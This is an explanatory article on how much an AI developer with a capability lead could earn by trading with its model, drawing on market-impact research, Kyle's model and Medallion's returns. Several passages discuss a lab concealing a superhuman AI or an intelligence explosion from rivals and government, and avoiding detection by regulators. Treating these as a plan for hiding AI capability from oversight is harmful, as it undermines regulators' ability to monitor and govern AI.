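# How much an AI lead could earn from trading, and how soon it would be noticed

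## Why might the owner of the best AI trade with it instead of selling it?

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly by selling access to their models, either by subscription or through an API (a programming interface) that charges by the amount of text processed. A developer whose AI forecast prices better than anyone else's could instead keep the model to itself and use the forecasts to trade shares, bonds and currencies. This choice arises mainly during an AI lead, a period in which one developer has AI distinctly more capable than anyone else's. Economists are interested in the choice because knowledge of future prices loses value as it spreads. It also matters to people who work on AI governance, because a developer that earns its money from trading needs no customers and so has little reason to show anyone what its AI can do.

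### The proposal and its forerunners

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI and the economy, argued on social media in March 2026 that financial markets are the easiest place to make money fast from a superhuman AI "almost by definition". The first lab to develop one, he wrote, "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could". He added, "Beats charging for API access." These quotations come from gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026). His argument rests mostly on the definition of superhuman AI, since an AI that outdoes people at every intellectual task also outdoes them at forecasting prices. Mollick did not estimate how much a lab could earn, which would also depend on how much money there is to win from other traders.

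Economists discussed profiting from an invention by trading on it long before AI. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, gave the example of Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and then spent years trying, largely without success, to stop people copying it. Whitney was also the first to know that cotton prices and the value of cotton land and the shipping business were about to change, and he could have speculated on all of them. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, a trader with a wealth of 200 learns for certain which of two possible futures will happen. He spends everything he has on claims that pay out in that future, which cost 0.3 each. When the news becomes public, their price rises to 0.5 and his wealth rises to 333.

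After buying, this trader wants the news to get out, because the price moves only when others believe it too. An AI trader has to keep its method secret, but it also profits from each forecast only when the rest of the market comes to agree with it.

Hirshleifer also saw that a speculator like Whitney can bet no more than he owns or can raise, and that people with money cannot easily tell real foreknowledge from a bluff. He also saw that other events, such as the weather, might move the price of cotton in the meantime. A large AI developer has far more capital than Whitney had and can prove its foreknowledge with a record of winning trades, but it still bears the risk of events nobody can forecast.

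*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a company might want to hide an intelligence explosion, a stretch of very fast progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Publicity could spur on its rivals or provoke its government into shutting it down or taking it over. The company would then need to raise money without selling its best AI. The post's main scenario puts the cost at $10–100 billion, the middle of a range from $70 million to $2 trillion that is based on rough extrapolation. The post suggests that the company could sell weaker models, or work with or compete in industries where each person's intellectual labour earns a very high return, such as quantitative finance, which is trading by statistical models and computers. The author thinks a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely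 but plausible. To pay for one, trading would have to earn tens of billions of dollars quickly, since the explosion might last only months.

### Basic market terms

An **edge**, or alpha, is the return a trader expects, before trading costs, above what investors normally earn for taking the same risk. Suppose a share costs $100 and the AI predicts it will trade at $103 in a month. If investors normally earn $1 a month for taking that much risk, the edge is $2, or 2%.

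To collect the profit, the trader has to find sellers. An exchange's **order book** lists the prices at which people are currently offering to buy and sell. Suppose it shows 500 shares for sale at $100.02, 800 at $100.05 and 2,000 at $100.10. A trader who wants 500 shares pays $100.02 each. A trader who wants all 3,300 pays about $100.08 on average, and the next buyer finds only higher prices. The price movement caused by the trader's own orders is called **market impact**.

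**Liquidity** is how easily people can trade large amounts without moving the price. If a bigger company's order book shows 10,000 shares on offer at $100.02, an order for 3,300 shares goes through entirely at that price, so the bigger company's shares are more liquid than the smaller company's.

**Short selling** lets a trader profit from forecasting that a price will fall. The trader borrows 1,000 shares, sells them at $100 each, buys them back at $95, returns them and keeps $5,000 less the lender's fee. If the price rises to $120 instead, the trader loses $20,000, and the potential loss has no limit.

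**Leverage** is the size of a trader's position, including the part bought with borrowed money, as a multiple of the trader's own capital. A fund that has $1 million, borrows $4 million and buys $5 million of shares has a leverage of five. An edge of 2% then earns the fund $100,000 before interest, or 10% of its own capital, but a 20% fall in the share price wipes that capital out. The lender is usually a prime broker, a bank that also holds the fund's securities and so can see what the fund owns.

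A market is **efficient** to the extent that its prices already reflect what people know. If a drug company announces good trial results at 8:00 and its share price jumps from $10 to $20 at the next trade, someone who reads the announcement at 8:05 can no longer profit from it.

### Using an edge or selling it

*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* (Abramovitch, 2026) makes the fullest case for keeping the model. Abramovitch, a former quantitative trader, expects AI companies to come under pressure to turn a profit, and doubts that they can do it by charging more for access when open-source competitors catch up within 6 to 12 months. He prefers trading because an edge earns more in total when only one trader uses it. He gave an example in the comments on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI researchers. If Bitcoin costs 1% more on one exchange than on another, and a trader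 can buy $100 million of it a year on the cheaper exchange to sell on the other, that trader earns $1 million a year. If he tells a second trader, their competition narrows the gap to perhaps 0.5%, and they share $500,000.

Abramovitch generalises this into a rule that the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. He offers no measurement, but there is some experimental support for the rule's direction. Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, trained neural networks to forecast and trade in a simulated market where all of them could read the same public record. As the larger network spread among a group that made up 55% of the market, the benefit to an investor of upgrading to it fell by 44%, averaged over three training runs. This happens because rivals with the better model trade on its conclusions, which moves the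 price to reflect them, and everyone can see the price. Extra computing power is then worth only what it reveals beyond the price. More than half the benefit still remained, so a model sold to traders would lose some of its value but not all of it.

Selling information puts other people's capital to work on it, as Hirshleifer noted. A fund with outside investors can do the same without handing the information over. Admati and Pfleiderer (1990), in *Direct and Indirect Sale of Information*, compared selling information directly with selling shares in a fund, for a monopolist whose customers are all alike. Direct sale lets the owner capture more of what the information is worth to buyers, while a fund gives the owner more control over how heavily people trade on it. With linear pricing, the better choice depends on how much of the information leaks out through market prices. With more flexible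 pricing, the fund always earns more. For an AI developer, this result favours a hedge fund over an API, at least where the customers are traders.

A reader of *How the AI Labs Make Profit* on LessWrong asked why shopping centre owners rent units to shopkeepers instead of running the shops themselves. Abramovitch answered that a landlord gains little by selling coffee, which has thin margins and many possible competitors, whereas trading has very high margins and rewards only whoever has the best model. Labs can hire the skills they lack, and many of their staff used to be traders. The same reader asked what a lab would gain if everyone else could do the same thing 12 months later. Abramovitch thought the gap was closer to six months, and replied that a short lead also hurts sales, since few customers will pay ten times as much for a slightly better model. That is fair, but a trading lab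 would still have only months to earn if rivals eroded its edge as fast as they copied its models.

The sums in this exchange count against the strong form of the proposal, in which a lab trades with its best model instead of selling it. Abramovitch guessed that a leading lab could set up a trading firm in under a year and make $1 billion or more after all expenses. Another participant used a figure of $44 billion for Anthropic's annual revenue in spring 2026, with about half left after the cost of running the models for customers. No lab would give up that income for $1 billion from trading. Either trading has to earn far more than that, or the lab has to do both. Abramovitch expects the lab to do both, selling its second-best models to the public and keeping the best for trading. His evidence that this has begun is thin and includes a rumour, which he traced to a social media post, that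 the start-up Safe Superintelligence trades internally.

According to *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, in the newsletter Big Technology, a company with a long lead does best to sell its models at a high markup, while one with a narrow lead may do better to keep its top model and build products that competitors cannot match. Mollick's lab, by contrast, has the longest lead imaginable and does not sell at all. The two can disagree because Big Technology has software products in mind, and a word processor remains useful when a competitor buys the same one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, rejected hoarding in an interview in the summer of 2026: "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

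Labs have held back their best models, but for other reasons and with much publicity. *Particularly dangerous* (Kutuzov, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model was too dangerous for public release, and published about 250 pages about it. OpenAI made a similar announcement a week later. In Mollick's scenario, the lab would have to withhold its model without announcing it.

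### Why prices leave something to find

An AI lead would earn nothing from trading if prices already contained everything worth knowing. Barucca and Morone (2025), in *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency*, set out three classic versions of the claim that they do. In a weakly efficient market, nobody can make a predictable profit from public market data such as past prices. Semi-strong efficiency extends this to all public information, including company reports, and strong efficiency extends it to private information as well. Barucca and Morone point out that these definitions sort traders by the information they have and leave out how well they can interpret it. An AI lead would be an advantage in interpretation, because the developer would get more out of the same filings everyone else reads.

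Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why prices cannot be perfectly efficient as long as information costs money. If prices revealed everything, people who paid for research would do no better than people who just looked at the price, so they would stop paying. But then prices would reflect no research, and somebody could profit by starting again. The market can therefore settle only where prices reveal some of the information but not all of it.

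Their model has one risky asset, whose payoff is the sum of a part that any trader can learn at a cost c and a part that nobody can learn. Informed traders buy when the news is good, and their buying raises the price, so uninformed traders can learn from the price. They cannot learn everything, because the supply of the asset also varies at random, and a high price may mean good news or merely few sellers. In real markets noise traders have this effect: people who trade for reasons unrelated to a security's value, such as a family selling shares to buy a house. Traders go on switching between paying for the information and doing without until both leave them equally well off. At that point

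1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and the learnable information, so it measures how much of that information the price reveals. The traders' risk aversion is a, and n is the variance of the learnable part of the payoff divided by that of the unlearnable part. The left side is therefore the share of the information still missing from the price. With n = 1 and ac = 0.05, that share is about 10.5%. Halving the cost lowers it to about 5%, because prices stay wrong by roughly the amount needed to pay the people who correct them.

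The effect of AI making information cheaper depends on who gets the AI. If the cost falls for everyone, more traders become informed, prices reflect more information, and the gain from being informed shrinks. Grossman and Stiglitz add that trading itself dries up as traders come to hold nearly the same beliefs. Their model doesn't cover a fall in cost for only one trader, since all its traders face the same cost, but by the same logic the outcome should be very different. The rivals still pay the old price for their research, so prices must still contain errors large enough to reward them, and the trader with the AI can profit from those errors at almost no expense. It can also trade on errors too small to justify paying a human analyst. Abramovitch imagines a hundred neglected markets in Chile, each with $10,000 of trade a day, that are worth $20 of computing apiece but not a trader's salary.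 Even if every market yielded 1% of its volume, the total would be $10,000 a day.

### What limits the profit, and what counts as being found out

In the Grossman–Stiglitz model, every trader is too small to affect the price. A developer that trades billions of dollars does affect it, and this market impact is the first of three limits on what the developer can earn. Its cost per share rises roughly with the square root of the order size. The second limit is capacity, the amount of capital beyond which a strategy earns no more money in total. The bitcoin gap, for example, pays at most $1 million a year, however rich the trader. The third limit is surveillance by brokers, exchanges and regulators, who may stop the trading or make it public.

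Surveillance can succeed to different degrees. If the staff of an exchange see that one account has bought ahead of the good news in ninety of the last hundred earnings announcements, they have **noticed** abnormal profits. If they get the broker's records and follow the account through a chain of holding companies to an AI developer, they have **traced** the profits to their owner. They have **attributed** the profits only if they conclude that the trades came from an unusually capable AI, and not from luck, ordinary skill or stolen information.

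One level does not have to lead to the next. The Medallion fund of the American firm Renaissance Technologies has had famous profits and a known owner for decades, but outsiders still do not know how it trades. If the owner were an AI developer, outsiders might work this out sooner, because they would already know that it builds AI. How much each level matters depends on what the developer wants. One that only wants the money can accept a reputation for brilliant trading, as Medallion's owners do. One that is hiding an intelligence explosion can tolerate the first level and perhaps the second, but not the third.

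## How does a trader's own buying and selling use up its profit?

A trader who wants to buy $200 million of a company's shares cannot buy them all at the current price. Even for the most heavily traded shares in Tokyo, the sellers at the best price typically offer only about 0.01% of a day's trading volume, as Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues found in *The "double" square-root law* (2025). The trader therefore splits the intended trade, or **metaorder**, into many small orders and places them over minutes or hours. If the trader buys too much, the market impact of these orders costs more than the forecast was worth.

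### The square-root law

On average, the impact of a metaorder follows a simple rule:

I = cσ√(Q/V)

I is the change in price between the first small order and the last, as a fraction of the price. Q is the size of the metaorder, and V is the total amount of the security traded in a day. σ is the daily volatility, or how far the price normally moves in a day. Most of the studies below measure it as the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices, as a percentage of the price. The constant c is near 1, and researchers estimate it from trading records.

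Suppose σ is 2% and c is 1. Buying 1% of the day's volume then raises the price by 0.2%, which matches the rule of thumb in *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (2012). Buying 4% raises it by 0.4%, so an order four times as large has only twice the impact. If the first million shares raise the price by 10 cents, the tenth million raise it by less than 2 cents.

Impact also hardly depends on how fast the trader buys. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) compares two metaorders of the same size but with different **participation rates**, the share of all trading in the security that a metaorder makes up while it lasts. One has a rate of 0.1%, and the other is ten times as fast, with a rate of 1%. Their impact is essentially the same.

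### How well the law fits

Researchers long disagreed about whether the exponent is exactly one half everywhere or varies from share to share. Most had only a single firm's trades to study. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used a record of every order sent to the Tokyo Stock Exchange between January 2012 and November 2019, with account identifiers that let them follow each trader. They treated each unbroken run of orders in one direction, by one trader on one day, as a metaorder, and kept the shares with more than 100,000 metaorders. The exchange renumbered its accounts in 2015, so they counted each share before and after that date as two cases, which gave them 2,299 cases in total.

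The exponent averaged 0.489 across these cases, with a standard deviation of 0.071. When Sato and Kanazawa simulated trading with an exponent of exactly 0.5, their method again returned 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062, so the small shortfall and most of the variation come from limited data. Correcting for this gives an average of 0.500. They also fitted the exponent separately for 1,293 active traders and got an average of 0.493, with no more variation than chance would produce. The constant c averaged 0.842 across shares.

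Evidence from elsewhere is less exact but consistent with this. In the studies that Said (2022) reviewed in *Market Impact*, the estimated exponent is between 0.4 and 0.6 for shares, futures, options and bitcoin.

Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, tested the law on Apple shares, using Nasdaq's full order feed for 178 trading days from December 2024 to August 2025. The feed is anonymous, so Vasaikar had to infer which trades belonged together. He split each day into 30-second intervals and counted each run of intervals with net buying, or with net selling, as one metaorder. The first 20 days produced 1,012 metaorders, which gave an exponent of 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.66) and a c of 0.69. When c was re-estimated weekly over the remaining days, it stayed between 0.63 and 1.01.

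A run of buying usually mixes the orders of several traders, which by one estimate doubles c, so Vasaikar also gives a corrected value of 0.34. This is much weaker evidence than the evidence from Tokyo, because it covers only one share and the method selects moments when buyers outweigh sellers, when the price would tend to rise anyway. It mainly shows the rough size of c for a large American share today.

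Maitrier and colleagues used the Tokyo records to test whether prices move because other traders suspect that a buyer knows something, or because of the orders themselves. They found that the law holds even for a single small order. Once the market has had time to absorb the order, its impact grows with the square root of its size q. That impact then fades in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the time since the order. The impact of a metaorder made of N equal orders is the sum of these N fading impacts. Since 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is roughly 2√N, the total impact is proportional to √q × √N, which equals √Q.

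They then shuffled the trader labels at random, so that each artificial "metaorder" consisted of unrelated people's orders. The artificial metaorders had the same impact as the real ones. This suggests that an AI's orders would cost about as much as anyone else's of the same size, as long as nobody could tell them apart.

Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Co-impact* from 7.7 million metaorders by institutional investors in American shares. When several investors traded the same share on the same day, the price moved with the square root of their combined net purchases, regardless of how much each investor bought. So a developer could not make a purchase cheaper by spreading it over ten accounts, and rivals who bought on the same forecast would make it more expensive.

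The cause of the law is still in dispute. One theory assumes that, among sellers who have not yet placed orders, almost none will sell at the current price, and each one-cent rise brings in more of them than the last. The number of shares available up to a given price then grows with the square of its distance from the current price, so a buyer of Q shares must move the price by an amount proportional to √Q. But the basic form of this theory predicts that the law begins to hold only at orders about 300 times larger than those where researchers see it begin.

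Bonart proposed another explanation in *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026). Competition among traders keeps prices close to a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. Bonart argues that one trader's impact must build up in the same way. Bouchaud and colleagues object that this explanation requires other traders to recognise which anonymous orders come from the same trader. If they did so by learning that trader's regular pattern, a rare, isolated metaorder should not follow the law. Yet such metaorders do seem to follow it in data from Capital Fund Management, the hedge fund where Bouchaud and colleagues work. Without an agreed cause, there is little basis for applying the law to trades much larger than those in the data.

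### Where the law stops, and how impact fades

The square root fits best for metaorders between about 0.1% and 10% of a day's volume. For smaller metaorders, *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* (Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues, 2018) found that impact is roughly proportional to size. *Beyond the square root* (Zarinelli and colleagues, 2014) argued that a logarithmic curve fits the full range of sizes better, and that the square root is a good approximation only over a couple of orders of magnitude.

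Measured impact levels off or even falls above 10%, but this is weak evidence that trading on a huge scale is cheap. Bucci and colleagues exclude these data in *Co-impact* because traders tend to buy more when the price happens to fall and less when it rises, so the largest completed purchases are often those made while the price was falling. The studies of the law also don't cover any metaorder larger than the rest of the market's trading combined.

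Very fast orders are another exception. At any moment, the visible order book of a typical share holds only about 1% of a day's volume, and it needs time to refill. The model in *Crossover from Linear to Square-Root Market Impact* uses a different formula for metaorders completed in less than about 45 seconds. The median metaorder in the data took 35 minutes. In the simulations of *How does latent liquidity get revealed in the limit order book?* (2018), when a trader buys very fast, hidden orders cannot reach the book in time, and in extreme conditions impact grows without limit.

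Speed may matter at ordinary rates too. *The two square root laws of market impact* (Durin, Rosenbaum and Szymanski, 2023) proposes a theory in which the impact of a given amount also rises with the square root of the participation rate, once that rate is large enough. Buying the same amount four times as fast would then cost twice as much. The Tokyo data show no such effect, but a trader whose forecast is good for only a few seconds would be trading outside the conditions those data cover.

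Once the trader stops buying, the price starts to fall back. In *Slow decay of impact in equity markets*, Bucci, Benzaquen and colleagues (2019) followed about 8 million metaorders in American shares. On average, about two-thirds of the peak impact remained at the close of the same day. Some earlier researchers had taken this level to be permanent, but the impact kept declining over the following days and reached roughly one-third of the peak after several weeks.

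The long-run figure is very uncertain. After a few weeks, ordinary price movements are much larger than the effect, and funds often keep buying the next day, which hides the decline until researchers correct for it. Another curve fitted to the same data falls to zero, with a margin of error of plus or minus 19% of the impact left at the end of the first day. Any impact that remains may also reflect real information behind the trades. Because the decline is slow, a trader who buys the same share every day makes the next day's purchases slightly more expensive.

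### The most profitable size

Suppose an AI correctly forecasts that a share is worth more than its current price by a fraction a, which is the edge. As the trader buys, the price climbs along the square-root curve. Said notes that the law holds throughout a metaorder and not only at its end, so the first shares cost almost nothing extra and the last cost the full impact I. The average of √q between 0 and Q is two-thirds of √Q, so the average extra cost is two-thirds of I. If the trader can later close the position at fair value without further cost,

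profit = aQ − (2/3)cσQ√(Q/V)

Another dollar of shares brings in a and costs the impact reached so far. The trader should therefore go on buying until the impact equals the edge, at which point

Q* = V(a/cσ)²

profit = aQ*/3 = Va³/(3c²σ²)

Price impact uses up two-thirds of the edge and leaves one-third as profit. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) finds the same two-thirds for a large order based on a lasting forecast, using a fuller model in which impact fades while the trader is still buying. Profit grows in proportion to market volume and to the cube of the edge. A trader with twice the edge can buy four times as much and earn twice as much on each dollar, which makes eight times the profit.

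Take a share with $10 billion of trading a day, σ of 2% and c of 0.7, close to Vasaikar's raw figure for Apple.

| Edge | Best size | Share of the day's volume | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $51 million | 0.5% | $17,000 |
| 0.2% | $204 million | 2% | $136,000 |
| 0.4% | $816 million | 8% | $1.09 million |
| 1% | $5.1 billion | 51% | outside the measured range |

These profits are small for such large purchases, and they depend heavily on c. With Vasaikar's corrected value of 0.34, an edge of 0.2% earns about $577,000. With the Tokyo average of 0.842, it earns about $94,000. The profits also depend on how σ is defined. If a price follows a random walk, the gap between its daily high and low averages about 1.6 times the standard deviation of its daily changes. Using the standard deviation as σ with a value of c estimated from the high–low gap therefore overstates both the best size and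 the profit by a factor of about 2.5.

In this example, the formula gives a trade size of 10% of the day's volume for an edge of 0.44%, more than half the day's volume for an edge of 1%, and more than four times the day's volume for an edge of 3%. It gives a profit of $459 million for the 3% edge, but no evidence supports that number.

A cautious trader would stop at 10%, or $1 billion, to stay within the law's range. At that size the average cost is about 0.3%, so a 1% edge earns about $7 million and a 3% edge about $27 million. With the trade capped, a better forecast of the same share adds only about $10 million for each extra percentage point of edge. To earn much more, the trader has to find other shares to buy.

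Selling can also cost money. If good news comes out and other people rush to buy, the trader can sell to them at the new price. Otherwise, the sale pushes the price down just as the purchase pushed it up. If the impact of the purchase has faded completely by then, the trader pays the average cost twice and should stop buying when the impact reaches half the edge. The best size falls to a quarter of Q*, and the profit falls by the same proportion. With the 0.2% edge, the trader then earns about $34,000 on a position of $51 million. If some of the purchase's impact remains, the trader sells from a higher price and does somewhat better.

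Buying too much reduces profit more than buying too little. A trader who buys only half of Q*, perhaps to stay hidden, still earns 79% of the maximum profit. At twice Q*, the profit falls to 34% of the maximum, and at 2.25 times Q* it is zero.

Hey and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when a trader misjudges impact. Using about 190,000 metaorders in futures, they estimated that impact grows with order size raised to the power 0.48. They calculated that a trader who assumes impact is proportional to size trades too cautiously and gives up some profit, while one who underestimates the cost of large orders can lose money even on correct forecasts.

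A trader who dislikes risk will buy less than Q*, as *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) shows by adding a charge for risk to the cost of impact. In the example, the $204 million position has an expected profit of $136,000, but its value typically changes by about $2.6 million in a day. If each position lasts a day, the trader needs around 1,400 independent trades of this kind before the expected total profit is twice its standard deviation.

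### What perfect information earns in Kyle's model

The square-root law describes how prices respond to orders but does not explain why anyone sells to a trader who knows more. Kyle (1985) built the standard model of this situation in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. The model has noise traders, an insider who knows exactly what a share will turn out to be worth, and market makers who set the price and take the other side of whatever the others want to trade.

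In the one-period version, everyone starts from a price p₀. The true value v varies around p₀ with standard deviation σv, and only the insider learns it. The insider orders x shares. The noise traders order u shares in total, a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σu, where negative numbers mean sales. The market makers see only the sum x + u. Because they compete, they set the price equal to the value they expect given that sum, and so break even on average.

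In equilibrium, the price rises by a fixed amount λ for each share of net buying:

p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

The insider does not know u in advance but expects it to be zero, so the expected profit is x(v − p₀ − λx). This is greatest when x = (v − p₀)/2λ. The market makers, for their part, choose λ so that the price is right on average, given how the insider trades. Only one value satisfies both conditions:

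λ = σv/2σu

With this λ, the insider orders (v − p₀)σu/σv shares and earns σvσu/2 on average.

Suppose the price is $100, σv is $3 and σu is one million shares. Each million shares of net buying then raises the price by $1.50. If an AI learns that the share is worth $103, it buys one million shares. This raises the expected price to $101.50, so the AI expects to earn $1.50 a share, or $1.5 million. Buying more would earn less, because the higher price would apply to the whole order. The average profit over all possible values of v is also $1.5 million.

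The insider's information is already perfect, so only bigger surprises or more noise trading can raise this figure. The market makers break even, so the insider's average profit equals the noise traders' average loss. Without noise traders, every order would come from the insider, and the market makers could work out v from its size. According to the lecture notes *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information*, someone with inside information makes more money in a widely held and frequently traded share, at least until they are caught.

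After this single round of trading, the price reflects half of the insider's information, in the sense that the variance of v given the price is half what it was before. The insider can profit from the rest only by trading again, so Kyle also modeled an insider who trades continuously until the value becomes public. This insider buys gradually, at a rate proportional to the gap between value and price divided by the time left. All the information reaches the price by the end, but the price looks like a random walk to the market makers throughout.

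If total noise trading over the period is the same as before, λ and the average profit both double, to σv/σu and σvσu. In the example, the insider now earns $3 million on average. Half comes from knowing that v differs from the opening price. The other half comes from correcting the noise traders' effect on the price, by buying after they have pushed it down and selling after they have pushed it up. An insider who learns only that the opening price is exactly right earns nothing in the one-period model, but $1.5 million here.

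In Kyle's model, impact is proportional to the size of the order, which disagrees with the measurements. In the earlier example (c = 0.7), buying 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 0.14%. A straight line through that point gives 0.56% for an order of 4%, while the square-root law gives 0.28%. With the straight line, an edge of 0.4% would justify a purchase of only $286 million and earn $571,000, about half of the $1.09 million in the table. Sato and Kanazawa therefore warn that λ, which economists use to measure liquidity, makes markets look less liquid for large traders than they are.

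In Kyle's model, unlike in the square-root calculation, market makers know how well informed the insider is and raise λ to match. Suppose the AI's forecasts are imperfect and typically differ from the opening price by $1.50 instead of $3. Its average profit in the one-period model is then $750,000, so doubling the typical edge only doubles the profit. With the square-root calculation's fixed c, doubling the edge multiplies the profit by eight.

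At first, real market makers would not know about a new AI lead, so the AI could trade at ordinary costs. If they kept losing money to it, they would have reason to charge everyone more. The impact studies cannot show how soon this would happen, because their estimates average over the orders of many investors, most of whom had no such advantage.

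## How much have the most profitable trading firms earned, and where did they stop growing?

A trader can get round the limits on a single trade by making thousands of different ones. Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund has done this since 1988 and earns several billion dollars a year, but its owners stopped it from growing long ago. Market makers such as Jane Street, which earn money by buying from and selling to everyone else, now take in much more and were still growing in 2026.

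### Medallion's returns

Jim Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker, founded Renaissance in 1982 and hired mathematicians, physicists and speech-recognition researchers instead of people from Wall Street. The firm discloses almost nothing about its Medallion fund, and the main public record of the fund's yearly returns is a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. Medallion returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Whyte's *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims* (2020).

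This figure is an arithmetic mean, the sum of the yearly returns divided by 31. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, calculated that $100 left in the fund for the whole period would have grown to $398.7 million, or about 63% a year compounded. The compound return is lower because returns vary from year to year. A fund that gains 100% one year and nothing the next has a mean return of 50% but a compound return of 41%.

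Renaissance's Medallion fund returned an average of almost 40% a year after fees from 1988 to 2023, according to *The 'Quant King' who shook the world of hedge funds* (Oster and Burton, 2024). *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets* (Teitelbaum, 2007) gives a compound annual return of 38.5% after fees from the end of 1989 to 2006.

Medallion's fees are unusually high. Renaissance first charged 5% of assets and 20% of profits each year, and later raised its share of profits to 44%, though Teitelbaum gives 36% for 2007. Bloomberg's *How Renaissance's Medallion Fund Became Finance's Blackest Box*, from 2016, puts the return before fees at almost 80%, higher than Zuckerman's 66%. Bloomberg's figure may assume that the highest fees applied throughout, in which case a 40% return after fees implies about 76% before them, but the fees were lower at first. The return before fees is the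 better measure of what the trading earns, because nearly all of Medallion's investors now work for Renaissance and the fees mostly move money from one employee to another.

After fees, Medallion gained 8.8% in 1988 and lost 4.1% in 1989. Simons's team then concentrated on short-term trading, and the fund gained 56% in 1990. Before fees, it had no losing year from 1988 to 2018.

Medallion typically holds thousands of positions at once, some that profit if prices rise and others if they fall, and many last no more than a week or two. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its trades. If each trade won or lost $1,000, the average gain at that rate would be $15. Over 10,000 independent trades, the expected profit would be $150,000 with a standard deviation of about $100,000, so the trader would lose money about one time in fifteen.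 Over a million such trades, the expected profit would be $15 million with a standard deviation of about $1 million, making a loss practically impossible.

Steady profits make borrowing safer. Zuckerman told Whyte that "ample and cheap leverage" was an overlooked reason for Medallion's returns. Most of Medallion's profit comes from the group that trades shares, which uses four to five times leverage, according to filings with the US Department of Labor that Bloomberg describes.

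Real trades are not fully independent, though, and leverage magnifies the losses when many fail together. In August 2007, several large quantitative funds had to sell at the same time, and the shares they all held fell in price. Medallion lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its value, in a few days. Its executives were about to start selling too when prices recovered, and the fund finished the year up 85.9%.

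Renaissance's Medallion fund had about $6 billion in assets in July 2007 and about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018. A 66% annual return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year before fees and tax. Renaissance had a long dispute with the US authorities over tax.

Medallion's profit on each trade is small. With leverage of five, its $10 billion supports positions worth $50 billion. Teitelbaum reports that it replaces its holdings "dozens of times each year". If it does so 50 times a year, it buys $2.5 trillion of securities and earns about 0.26% on each purchase after trading costs.

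### Why the owners keep the fund small

Renaissance stopped accepting new outside money into its Medallion fund in 1993. It removed the last outside investors in 2005 because Simons had found that too much capital hurt the fund's returns, according to The Wealth Advisor's *Renaissance Suffers $11 Billion Exodus With Meager Quant Returns* (2021). In 2016, the firm capped Medallion at $9–10 billion and paid out the profits every six months. The fund earned more than 29% after fees in every year from 2010 to 2018, but it was about the same size at the end of that period as at the start.

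No investor could have collected Cornell's $398.7 million, because the fund would not have kept the profits invested. At 63% a year, $10 billion would have grown to more than $1.3 trillion in ten years.

The cap is good evidence that Medallion's capacity is limited, because banks were willing to lend to Renaissance and investors were eager to join. The owners may also have wanted to limit how much of their own wealth was at risk, but that would not explain why they turned away outsiders, who would have carried their own risk and handed over 44% of their profits. Refusing them makes sense if the owners would have earned less with outside money in the fund.

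Most funds keep growing well past this point. Berk and Green explained why in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (2004). In their model, investors cannot observe a manager's skill directly, so they judge it from past returns and move their money to managers who have done well. As a fund grows, its trades become more expensive and its return falls. Investors keep adding money as long as they expect to earn more than they would from an index fund, which holds the whole market. They stop when the manager's remaining edge only just covers the fee, so they earn an ordinary return even though the manager has real skill.

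Suppose a manager can earn 20% more than the market on the first dollar, and this edge falls by one percentage point for every $1 billion in the fund. The total gain over the market is the size of the fund multiplied by its remaining edge:

| Size of fund | Edge | Gain over the market |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 15% | $750 million |
| $10 billion | 10% | $1 billion |
| $15 billion | 5% | $750 million |
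| $18 billion | 2% | $360 million |

With a fee of 2% of assets, outsiders keep adding money until the fund reaches $18 billion, when the fee takes the whole $360 million. An owner who trades only with his own money stops at $10 billion and keeps $1 billion. Berk and Green's manager can also earn $1 billion with outsiders' money, either by charging them 10% or by accepting more money and putting the surplus in an index fund. An owner-only fund stops growing earlier than an open fund that charges a low fee and trades with all the money it receives.

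The square-root law gives a similar result, with the total profit falling to zero at 2.25 times the best size.

At its best size, such a fund still has a high average return, but adding another dollar of capital would not increase its profit. Similarly, Medallion's 66% return does not mean that an eleventh billion dollars would have earned another $660 million. An AI developer with far more capital than Renaissance would therefore not earn far more profit unless it also had forecasts that Renaissance lacks or traded in markets that Renaissance does not.

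### The funds for outsiders

Renaissance also runs funds open to outside investors. It started the first, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF), in August 2005. RIEF buys US shares and keeps them for months or longer. Simons said at the time that it could in theory manage as much as $100 billion. By September 2007, it had $25.6 billion. That October, Renaissance started a second fund, for commodities, with a claimed capacity of $50 billion.

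RIEF aimed to beat the S&P 500 by four to six percentage points a year before fees, according to Institutional Investor (2020). If it had met this target with the full $100 billion, it would have beaten the index by $4–6 billion a year. Medallion was earning about $6.6 billion with a tenth of the capital.

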